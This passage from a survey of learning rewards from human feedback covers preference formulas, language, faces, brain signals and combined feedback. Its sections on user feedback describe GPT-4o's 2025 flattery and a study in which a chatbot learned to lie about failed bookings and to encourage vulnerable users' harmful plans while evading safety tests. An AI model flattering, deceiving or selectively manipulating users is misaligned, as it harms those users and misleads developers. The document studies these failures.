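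### Why the wrong formula often works anyway

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that so many systems succeed while assuming summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The reward model in such a system learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, not the reward itself. This quantity is an advantage measured against the best policy instead of the current one.

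In the corridor, a step towards the door gets 0 and a step away gets −2. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards still walks to the door, because no step gets more than 0. It may even learn faster than it would from the true reward, because it is penalized immediately for every wrong step.

This works only if the best action in every situation scores 0. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't guarantee that, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which segment has the higher total. If the fitted scores are 3 and 1 instead of 0 and −2, the robot can once again earn more by pacing up and down than by walking to the door.

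Knox and colleagues recommend a simpler approach, similar to TAMER's, in which the agent takes the action with the highest score and doesn't add up future scores. They argue that chatbots are usually trained this way already, because training optimises each reply for its own score and ignores later turns of the conversation. This is correct if the score is an advantage, but hard to justify if it is a reward. *RoDiF* (2026) uses the advantage version of the formula to fine-tune robot policies from human preferences.

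### Getting people to fit the formula

A designer who doubts the formula can try to do without one. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) describes a method for learning from comparisons that doesn't require knowing how reward translates into choice. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead kept the formula and changed how people expressed their preferences, without trying to change the preferences themselves.

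They tested three interventions in the same delivery game. The first displayed each segment's summed reward or regret next to the clip. The second taught people to calculate one of these values, and the third only reworded the question. The table shows whether people's choices moved closer to the intended formula than those of an untreated group.

| Intervention | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
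|---|---|---|
| Display the number beside each clip | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then ask about another | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | Slightly | No significant change |

Displaying the number isn't practical, since a designer who could calculate it would already know the reward. Training is practical, but people who had learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards.

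In the second game, the choices of people who had received no training fitted the regret formula better than the trained people's choices fitted summed reward. This is further evidence that regret is closer to how people judge by default.

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The rewording for summed reward asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the one for regret asked which path reflected "better decision-making". Rewards learned from answers to the reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often in both cases, although the shift towards regret was too small to be statistically significant.

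Getting people's answers to follow a formula more closely doesn't always produce a better reward. In the first game, training people to judge by summed reward made the learned rewards worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the formula, since even answers that follow it closely may not reveal the best policy. The groups in the training and rewording experiments were also small, with nine or ten people each.

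The researchers suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of answer, those about outcomes and those about decisions. For example, a person can prefer a winning lottery ticket to a losing one and still think that buying the ticket was a mistake. An algorithm learns more from both answers than from either alone if it knows which question each one belongs to.

### Options the person never considered

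Even a perfect model of how people choose fails if the algorithm is wrong about their options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

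The researchers simulated this with demonstrations in four grids containing lava. They gave the simulated person one list of possible routes and the robot another, then measured how much return the robot lost by using its own list instead of the person's. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

In most runs, the robot's wrong list of the person's options caused no loss, because the robot still found the same route. The average loss was also close to 0 whenever the robot's list and the person's actual options both included the best route. When only the robot's list included it, the average loss was 0.23 if the list also covered everything the person could have done, and 2.06 if it lacked some of the person's options. The largest loss in a single run was almost 25 points.

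Those disasters happen when the person picks the best of a bad set of routes, but the robot thinks every other route they could have picked was better. Suppose someone can choose between only two long routes through lava and takes the one with slightly less of it. If the robot thinks the alternatives were all shorter and had less lava, it concludes that the person likes long walks and lava. Knowing the choice formula more accurately makes the robot more confident in this conclusion, which is the opposite of what the person wants.

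Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options when in doubt, since this makes it less likely that the person's choice will be the worst one on it. But a long list doesn't help in the peanut example, where the robot's mistake was to include a bag the shopper never saw. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's list also included one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot lost 0.67 points because of that extra route.

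### How far a small error can spread

No model of human choice is exactly right, and even a small error in the model can make the inferred reward useless. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for actions that vary continuously, such as steering. For any set of such demonstrations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the one the algorithm infers.

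That imaginary person differs from the model only at the actions in the recording, which would be a strange coincidence. Hong and colleagues therefore also prove that the average squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model of the person, if behaviour responds to the reward in a regular way. For example, someone who already prefers the detour around a colleague must not switch back to the direct path as keeping their distance from the colleague becomes more important to them. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this condition, though the paper includes a simple navigation task that violates it.

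The researchers checked the result with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so treating them as skilled pilots gave poor estimates. The estimates improved as the researchers gradually shifted their model from a skilled pilot towards the players' real behaviour. They saw no sign that a small error in the model of the player caused a large error in the inferred reward.

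Skalse and Abate prove that the reward inferred from demonstrations can be almost unrelated to the true one if the learner is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor or about how actions change the world.

Suppose a person loses 9 points for entering a room and gains 10 for leaving it one step later. If their discount factor is 0.9, the visit is worth −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, so it has no effect on what they do, even if both amounts are a thousand times larger. With a discount factor of 0.95, the same visit is worth 0.5 points, and a thousand times that could outweigh everything else in the task. The learner can't tell from the person's behaviour whether their reward contains such a term, but a small error in the discount factor makes the term matter.

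Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for keeping the mug upright are numerically very close, but they lead to opposite behaviour.

The two papers are compatible because they cover different situations. Hong and colleagues measured average error in experiments with a single unknown number, such as the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate allow every conceivable reward and study what the learner can guarantee in the worst case. They note that a designer may be able to avoid some of their results by ruling out the problematic rewards in advance. A reward made of a few features, such as the mug's angle and its distance from people, leaves little room for hidden reward terms tied to entering and leaving a room. A simple model of the person may then be good enough, as long as the features include everything the person cares about.

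## Can a reward be drawn from what people say or how they react?

When a robot arm carries a mug too close to a laptop, a person can say "stay further from the laptop", or just wince. The remark identifies the feature the person cares about, which an algorithm would have to infer from a push or a comparison. But neither the remark nor the wince provides a numerical reward.

An algorithm can turn a person's remark into weights on the features of a reward, or into a comparison between the path the robot took and a better one. It can also train on the words directly, without a reward.

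### From a remark to reward weights

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, treat a remark as a statement about features. Their method first extracts the remark's sentiment, meaning how positive or negative it is, and the features it concerns. It then looks for weights that explain the sentiment:

sentiment = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + random error,

where w₁ is the weight of the first feature and f₁ is the share of the remark that concerns it.

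Different kinds of remark refer to different features. "Good job" refers to all the features of what the robot just did. "You should have gone to the living room" refers to the features of a different action, while "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" names the feature directly.

Suppose a robot has just kept a mug upright and well away from a laptop, but has no information yet about how much weight to give either feature. With the paper's settings, the standard deviation of its estimate for each weight starts at 5. If the person says "good job", both standard deviations fall only to 3.6, because the praise could be for either feature. If the person praises the distance from the laptop, the standard deviation for that weight falls to 0.7.

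The researchers had 104 pairs of people play a game to see how people teach when they can say anything. One player, the learner, steered a robot that collected coloured shapes, without knowing what the shapes were worth. The other, the teacher, knew their values and sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. Teachers evaluated the learner's behaviour in 63% of rounds, described the shapes in 34% and named a better action in only 6%. They mostly began with descriptions and moved on to praise as the learner improved.

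Another 148 people then taught one of three programs. The table shows the average score as a percentage of the highest possible one.

| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Program that takes remarks literally | 34.7% |
| Neural network trained on the earlier games | 35.0% |
| Program that also considers what people leave unsaid | 42.8% |
| Human learners in the earlier games | 44.3% |

The best program added two assumptions to the literal one. If a teacher mentioned something without praise or blame, as in "pink circles", the program assumed approval. It also lowered the weights of features the teacher didn't mention. With these rules, it did almost as well as human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores.

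The rules work better in this game than they would in a kitchen. "Stay further from the laptop" contains no word of praise or blame either, so a program that treats a bare mention as approval could infer that the person likes having the mug near the laptop. A current language model would interpret the sentence correctly, but it would still have to estimate how much longer a path the person would accept to gain ten centimetres of distance, because the remark doesn't specify this trade-off.

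### What to do, or what matters

A person could also tell the robot to "go round the left side". This instruction picks an action, whereas "keep drinks away from electronics" describes what the person values. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) show in *How to talk so AI will learn* that the better choice depends on how long the robot will have to act on its own.

In an invented example, the instruction earns the robot 2 points on the current delivery but only 0.2 on each later one, when the laptop may be somewhere else. The description earns 1.5 points on the current delivery, since the robot may choose a slightly worse path, and 1 point on each later one. The instruction is better for a single delivery, but over two the description is already better, with an average of 1.25 points per delivery against 1.1.

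The researchers tested this with 99 people, who advised imaginary tourists on which mushrooms to pick. Some tourists would visit only the patch the adviser could see, while others would go on to one or three unknown patches. Advisers mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions to the others.

An algorithm can use this habit to infer how broadly a remark applies. An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about the present situation, so the algorithm should be careful about generalising from it, while a description suggests that the speaker is thinking further ahead. A program that made this inference chose better mushrooms in new patches than one that took remarks literally, averaging a reward of 0.94 rather than 0.79.

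The remarks also sped up ordinary trial and error. Over 25 choices, a program fell 12.1 points short of the best possible total without advice, 10.2 points short when it took the advice literally, and 9.6 points short when it also inferred how far ahead the adviser was thinking.

People were more honest than the theory predicted. An adviser can sometimes help a tourist more by exaggerating, such as by saying spotted mushrooms are worth 2 points when they are worth 1. Advisers regularly chose the true statement instead, so an algorithm can rely more on the values people state. However, they chose from menus of phrases with fixed meanings, so the experiment didn't include the vagueness of ordinary speech.

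### A remark as a comparison with a better attempt

Both methods need a list of features written in advance. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for one by turning remarks into comparisons.

The system represents each trajectory and each remark as a vector, a list of numbers. It learns these vectors from pairs of trajectories, where each pair comes with a remark about how the second differs from the first, such as "move closer to the cube". Training adjusts the vectors until the change from the first trajectory's vector to the second's points in roughly the same direction as the remark's vector. The remarks only describe differences, so nobody has to judge which trajectory is better at this stage.

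A person then watches one attempt and says, for example, "move farther from the stove". The system adds the remark's vector to the attempt's vector. The sum represents an imagined attempt that resembles the real one but stays farther from the stove. The system records that the person prefers the imagined attempt to the real one, and fits a reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry formula.

The system also learns from what the person didn't say. They could have asked the robot to slow down but mentioned the stove instead, so distance from the stove probably needs improving more than speed does. The system therefore also ranks the imagined attempt above those that other remarks would have produced.

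The researchers also tested a simulated robot that learned no reward and instead changed its last attempt to fit each new remark. It improved at first, then sometimes got stuck alternating between good but imperfect attempts, because it ignored earlier remarks. A reward model avoids this by fitting all the remarks together.

Ten people taught a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan on the stove. Each person gave 20 typed remarks and 20 comparisons, with half the people starting with remarks and half with comparisons. They rated the remark-based method 23.9% higher on average across the survey questions. Remarks also took 11.3% less time per answer than comparisons, even including typing, probably because people had to watch only one attempt instead of two.

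| Satisfied with the method's… | Remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 people | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Remarks are easier to give than comparisons in some ways, but people still have to think of something to say, and the time this took varied more than the time they took to choose between two clips.

The results favour language, but the test was small and the comparisons were between randomly chosen clips, which often teach a robot little. The system can also interpret remarks only about objects that appeared in its training data. Training pushes all remark vectors towards the same length, which makes it hard for the system to distinguish "a bit further" from "much further". A remark, like a push on a robot arm, therefore indicates the direction of an improvement more clearly than its size.

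### Training on the words themselves

An algorithm can learn from comments without fitting a reward. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, describes a method in which a language model revises its answer after a human comment and then trains on the revision, which serves as a demonstration that the person didn't have to write.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) develops this idea in two ways. In both, a judge writes a critique of the model's first answer. One method lets the model try again using the critique, then trains it to give the better second answer on its first try. The other trains the model to predict the critique, so it can criticise and revise its own work when no judge is available.

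*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model on answers paired with the comments they received. The model learns which kinds of answer receive which comments, so a user can then request an answer that fits a favourable comment. Training on comments preserves mixed opinions, whereas a reward would reduce "accurate but far too long" to one middling number, possibly the same one as for "short but partly wrong".

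A critique can also make a reward more precise. The reward model in *Text2Grad* (2025) writes a critique and marks phrases in the answer as positive or negative. Training then discourages the faulty phrases without penalising the sound sentences around them, which a single score for the whole answer can't do.

These methods show that written comments contain a useful training signal, but the comments often come from other language models. Such comments are easy to collect in large numbers, but it is unclear how well the methods would work with the vague or contradictory things people say. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model's critiques may also be biased, and that training can reinforce the bias.

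### Reading faces

A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and people may react before an event, during it or some time after it.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded people's faces during a task with known rewards and trained a neural network to predict the rewards from the recordings, without trying to work out what each expression means. The network's input doesn't include what the agent is doing, so in principle it can also be used with faces recorded during other tasks.

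For the recordings, 17 people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid them according to the taxi's earnings so that they would care about the outcome. Participants knew a camera was recording their reactions but not that a program would learn from them.

Before training the network, six of the researchers tested whether people could do the task. They watched the recorded faces next to a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and tried to rank the three objects by value. On average they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Only one did significantly better than chance, with 78%.

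The network also ranked the objects significantly better than chance on recordings it hadn't seen. Ten new people then watched a taxi that learned from their faces as it drove. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi driving at random. In seven, it ended up giving the highest probability to rewards that lead to the best driving.

The researchers also tested the network on another task, using faces recorded while 14 of the original participants watched a robot arm sort rubbish. With data from all the viewers averaged, the network's ranking of eight attempts had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging helps because it reduces the effect of one person's blank stare or stray smile.

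These results are modest, and the conditions were favourable. Participants sat alone in a quiet room with nothing to do but watch, and they had money at stake. In a real kitchen, a frown may be a reaction to something else, such as a message on a phone. Cui and colleagues warn that a company could use the same method to read people's reactions to adverts or political messages without their consent.

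### Reading brain signals

When people see something go wrong, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, called an error-related potential, that electrodes on the scalp can detect. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used this signal to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles.

A neural network called the decoder uses two seconds of brain activity to estimate the probability that the person has just seen an error. The reward is 1 minus that probability, so a move that looks 80% likely to be an error earns 0.2. The system adds this to a basic reward for finishing the task and a penalty for collisions.

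The decoder was 70–90% accurate for most of the 12 people in the data, but barely better than chance for some. Even so, the extra reward made a large difference. The table shows results from the last third of training.

| Source of reward | Success rate | Deviation from the ideal path (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0% | 0.52 |
| The same, plus brain signals | 39% | 0.45 |
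| The same, plus a detailed hand-written reward | 54% | 0.43 |

Kim and colleagues call the brain-signal results comparable to those of the hand-written reward, which is generous given the gap of 15 percentage points in success rate. However, success rates varied so much between runs that the true gap is uncertain. Weighting the brain signals more heavily than the default improved learning.

Even a mediocre decoder can give a useful reward. Suppose it scores each move 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time for good and bad moves alike. A good move then gets 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.2. The gap is 0.6 instead of the 1 that a perfect decoder would give, and at 70% accuracy it is 0.4, but good moves still score higher, and the agent can average over thousands of moves.

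Averaging the output of a brain-signal decoder helps only if the decoder's errors are random. If people's brains also react to moves that are merely surprising, the decoder will penalise an unusual but excellent path every time.

The experiment couldn't detect such a problem because nobody watched the simulated arm. Kim and colleagues instead replayed brain recordings from an earlier study in which people had watched a different robot. Their results show that learning can work despite a decoder's mistakes, but not that a person's brain would react to the arm's wrong moves as errors.

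### When to ask for a thumbs-up

A system that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can ask for each rating or wait for the person to volunteer it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in virtual reality.

The 44 participants sorted coloured objects in a virtual workshop while a humanoid robot brought and removed crates, sometimes crossing the paths of two other robots. A pop-up window showed the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" For 21 people, it appeared after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt. The other 23 opened it themselves whenever they wanted.

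| | Prompted | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of thumbs-up | 93% | 78% |

People who were prompted gave more answers, and the study found no credible difference between the groups in mental load or in the time they spent on each answer.

But the prompted answers had little relation to how safe people felt. After the session, participants filled in a questionnaire on perceived safety. In the unprompted group, people who had felt safer gave a larger share of thumbs-up. By the study's estimates, each step up the safety scale almost tripled the odds of a thumbs-up in that group, but raised them by only about 7% in the prompted group, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

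The unprompted group also gave more thumbs-down in total, roughly 1.2 per person compared with 0.6 in the prompted group, if we multiply the averages. If the main goal is to teach the robot when it has come too close, the unprompted answers contain about twice as many useful examples, even though there are fewer of them.

Coroiu and colleagues give two reasons why the prompts may have drawn such positive answers. The prompts appeared just as the robot finished part of its job, when people may have been pleased with it. The robots also always stopped before colliding, so people could truthfully call the distance "sufficient" even if they had found it uncomfortable. Better timing or wording might therefore remove much of the difference.

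The participants worked at the research institute that ran the study, not in a factory, and no robot learned from their answers. The researchers excluded four other people who completed the session but gave no feedback. If all four were in the unprompted group, as seems likely, including them brings that group's average to about 4.5 answers.

The researchers also suggest that unprompted answers depend more on physical danger, which they measured by how soon the robot would have hit someone if it had kept going. Their estimates don't support this, because thumbs-down in the unprompted group were no more common after closer passes. The prompted group's answers seemed to become more negative, but this effect was also too uncertain to rely on. The evidence for unprompted feedback therefore concerns people's general sense of safety, not particular near misses.

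### Approval from millions of users

Chat services collect huge numbers of reactions that users volunteer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, will respond to a message with a "love" reaction. The model was trained on a million conversations, one in ten of which included such a reaction.

The replies the reward model scored highest were often warm, emotional farewells. One included the line "Keep shining your light!" Users tend to send love reactions when a pleasant conversation is ending, so the model learned to give farewells high scores. It was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

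OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company trains its models on several rewards at once, and it believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably made the shift towards flattery worse.

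An invented example shows how adding a reward can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.6 from the thumbs ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, with 0.74 against 0.69. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, with 0.75 against 0.70. The two answers tie at 40%, and a model trained to maximise the total can change its behaviour abruptly around that point, although neither reward has changed.

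It isn't certain how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because the update included several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects. OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

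OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training. The company tried the new model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. These users liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the user results and released it. Bansal and colleagues had found a milder version of this problem, in which a reward model looks better when people test it with the same kind of feedback that trained it.

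Collecting more thumbs would have made the problem worse. Suppose flattery raises the share of thumbs-up from 50% to 53%. With 100 thumbs for each style of answer, the random error in each share is about 5 percentage points, so an algorithm would probably miss the difference. With a million for each, the error is 0.05 points, and the algorithm will reliably learn to flatter. Noise partly protects against a small bias by hiding it, but that protection disappears when a signal is easy to collect and people give it consistently and in huge numbers.

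### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

The chatbot had already been through safety training and behaved almost entirely well at first. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful ways to win approval. When a flight booking failed and the user couldn't see that it had, the chatbot said the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. It also encouraged users who wanted support for drug use or violence.

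In those tests, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore ran another version where most users preferred responsible advice and only a few rewarded encouragement. Even when these vulnerable users were only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

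Manipulation of a vulnerable 2% of users would be hard to detect from average approval. If it raised their approval from 50% to 100%, overall approval would rise by only one percentage point, which a company would probably take for a small improvement.

The simulated vulnerable users were easy to spot because their descriptions implied they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Real users give subtler clues, but current models are far better at noticing them than this one was. The study doesn't show how common such manipulation is in practice, but it shows that a model can learn to treat a small group of users differently, so a developer can't assume that the group's unusual feedback will be outweighed by everyone else's.

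Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped somewhat, but sometimes led the chatbot to manipulate more subtly. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

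## Should an agent combine kinds of feedback, and how should it choose what to ask?

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o came after the company added another reward to the several it already used. Combining signals is still attractive, because each kind of feedback leaves a different part of the reward undetermined. But someone has to decide how much weight each kind gets, and a robot that can ask for feedback also has to choose its next question and decide when to stop asking.

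### One demonstration, then comparisons

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called DemPref. The robot first uses the person's demonstration to estimate the probability of each possible set of reward weights. It then asks the person to compare trajectories and updates these probabilities after each answer. Demonstrations and comparisons have separate rationality coefficients.

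In simulations, one demonstration and 10 comparisons taught a robot as much as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. But on an arm-reaching task where good demonstrations were hard to produce, the robot learned more slowly from three demonstrations than from one, because the additional mediocre demonstrations made it more confident in a slightly wrong reward.

Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach for a target without hitting a block or lifting its hand too high. They gave demonstrations by steering it with a keyboard. Each person taught the arm once with five demonstrations and once using DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Palan and colleagues chose these amounts because both had worked about equally well for teaching a simulated robot.

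People then watched the results in a layout different from the one used in training. They significantly preferred the DemPref robot's performance and would rather use DemPref for a similar job (p = 0.0201 for both). But they didn't rate DemPref as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), although many had struggled with the keyboard. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or about 11 minutes for 15 questions, and several people complained about the wait.

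The robots that learned only from demonstrations did surprisingly badly. Several had learned to give so much weight to avoiding the block that they didn't reach for the target when the block was closer than in training.

The study shows that replacing four awkward demonstrations with 15 comparisons helped. Nobody taught the robot with comparisons alone, so the study doesn't show that people need the remaining demonstration. The evidence for keeping it comes from the simulations.

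### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested more types of feedback on a larger scale, using ten simulated environments that included walking and swimming bodies, a robot arm and highway driving. A program that knew the true reward, rather than people, produced all the feedback, with 10,000 pieces of each type.

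| Feedback type | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Ratings | A score from 1 to 10 for a segment, based on its return |
| Comparisons | The better of two segments |
| Demonstrations | A segment by a well-trained agent, ranked above random behaviour |
| Corrections | A well-trained agent's improved version of a segment, ranked above the original |
| Descriptions | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
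| Comparisons of descriptions | The better of two such groups |

Other types of feedback often matched or beat comparisons. The two kinds of description generally led to the best behaviour, though demonstrations did best in the swimming task. In three environments, some types of feedback produced agents as good as the well-trained ones. In others, such as a four-legged walker called Ant, agents trained on any type of feedback did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

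The success of descriptions is less impressive than it sounds. Each one gave the algorithm nearly the true reward for a small group of moments, whereas a rating or comparison covered up to 50 steps at once. To provide these descriptions, a person would have to work out what the moments in each of 10,000 groups had in common and put a value on each group. The test also did not account for how long a person would need to give each type of feedback.

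Metz and colleagues then added errors to the feedback. In the two environments they examined most closely, errors reduced agreement with the true reward most for reward models trained on ratings and comparisons, and less for those trained on descriptions. Reward models trained on demonstrations agreed poorly with the true reward from the start, but errors changed this little. Moderate errors sometimes improved the behaviour of agents trained on corrections. The researchers suspect that errors mostly affected near-ties, so the model learned more from clear differences.

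A reward model's agreement with the true reward predicted poorly how well an agent trained on it would behave. In the Ant task, reward models agreed closely with the true reward, but the agents trained on them did badly. With a simulated humanoid, agents came close to expert performance using reward models that agreed with it much less.

Both results make sense given how an agent uses rewards. Many different rewards lead to the same behaviour, as Knox and colleagues found when they treated learned advantages as rewards. A model trained to rank expert segments above random ones may therefore get the size of most rewards wrong and still guide the agent towards expert behaviour. But the researchers measured agreement on recorded behaviour, and an agent in training tries things that aren't in the recordings. A model can be accurate on 99% of familiar situations and still give a high reward to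 one strange movement, which the agent will then learn to repeat.

### Why averaging can fail

Metz and colleagues also tried the simplest way to combine feedback. They trained one reward model for each of the six types and averaged the predictions. In HalfCheetah, a task with a running two-legged body, the average worked as well as the best single type. In Walker2d, another walking task, it did no better than a typical single type and sometimes worse. A second version gave less weight to models with more uncertain predictions, but failed in similar ways. In preliminary tests, they got better results from a few well-chosen types than from all six.

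Averaging can go wrong because the models may use different scales. Suppose a model trained on comparisons gives the upright mug path a return of 3 and the tilted path 2, while a model trained on ratings gives them 20 and 24. The averages are 11.5 and 13, so the robot tilts the mug. But comparisons don't determine the scale of a reward, so the first model could equally have fitted the same answers with returns of 30 and 20. The averages would then be 25 and 22, and the robot would keep the mug upright, even though nobody's feedback had changed.

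### One hidden reward for every answer

MAVRL, the method of Baur and colleagues, avoids this by fitting a single reward to all the feedback. It assumes that the person has one reward in mind and that every answer, whatever its type, is evidence about it.

A neural network first estimates the reward for each situation and action, along with how uncertain the estimate is. A second network estimates the return that will follow each action, which the algorithm needs to interpret demonstrations and stops.

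Each type of feedback has its own formula for the probability of the person's answer, assuming the estimated reward is correct. Comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, and ratings use bands whose edges the algorithm can learn. The formula for demonstrations assumes that the person is more likely to take an action if it leads to a higher return.

For stops, the chance that the person intervenes depends on how much the robot's recent actions have cost. If Δ is how far an action falls short of the best one, the chance of a stop at a given step is

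1 − exp(−λ × (Δ now + ρ × Δ one step ago + ρ² × Δ two steps ago + …)),

where λ is how strict the person is and ρ is how much they still mind earlier mistakes. With λ and ρ both at 0.5, a single mistake that costs 1 point has a 39% chance of provoking a stop. If the robot makes the same mistake again on the next step and the person hasn't stopped it yet, the chance rises to 53%.

Finally, the algorithm adds up the logarithms of all these probabilities and adjusts the reward to maximize the total. Two further terms keep the reward estimates moderate and consistent with the estimated returns. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so an answer counts for more if its probability varies greatly between candidate rewards. This means nobody has to decide how much weight to give a demonstration relative to a comparison.

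But designers still influence the weighting when they set the rationality coefficient for each type of feedback. MAVRL replaces an arbitrary weight with a number that someone could measure, which is an improvement only if designers measure it or let the algorithm estimate it.

### More types or just more answers?

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL with simulated demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. In the table, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an agent trained on the true reward. In the first test, the method that combined types received all the answers that the single-type methods had received separately. In the second, every method received the same total number of answers.

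| Task | First test: best single type | First test: all four | Same total: best single type | Same total: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Grid with one distant goal | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
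| Lunar Lander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

The combination of all four types loses its clear lead on the grids when every method gets the same total number of answers. It had 385 answers on each grid in the first test, but only 64 to divide among the four types in the second. Some pairs of types still did well with 64. For example, demonstrations and ratings together scored 99.1 on the cliff grid and 88.2 on the grid with one distant goal, more than any single type. Using two types that complement each other can therefore work better than collecting a few answers of every type.

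MAVRL compares more favourably with averaging. An agent using the average of separately trained reward models scored 54.9 on the cliff grid and 47.3 on the trap grid, while MAVRL scored 100.0 and 95.3 in the first test.

Combining types also protected the agent from some bad feedback. On the first two grids, it kept at least 90% of its score when the comparisons, ratings or stops were much less reliable than the algorithm assumed. When the demonstrations were unreliable instead, it kept only 38% on one grid and 50% on the other. These grids had just one demonstration among hundreds of other answers, but a demonstration contains many actions, and the algorithm treated each as the choice of a near-perfect expert. Ghosal and colleagues had warned about this kind of overconfidence.

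All of MAVRL's results come from simulated people whose answers followed the same formulas the algorithm used to interpret them. The tests with unreliable feedback changed the numbers in those formulas or added noise, but none of the simulated people judged by regret, overlooked options or changed their standards halfway through. Baur and colleagues list real human feedback as future work.

### Questions a person can answer

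An algorithm that tracks its uncertainty about the reward can use that uncertainty to choose questions. Asking the question whose answer it finds hardest to predict, which is the obvious rule, can produce questions that no person could answer.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give the example of a car learning how fast its owner likes to merge onto a motorway. The car treats every speed from 20 to 30 mph as equally likely to be the owner's favourite. Asking "24.9 or 25.1 mph?" divides the possibilities exactly in half, but the owner can't feel the difference.

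The alternative is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is

uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the possible rewards.

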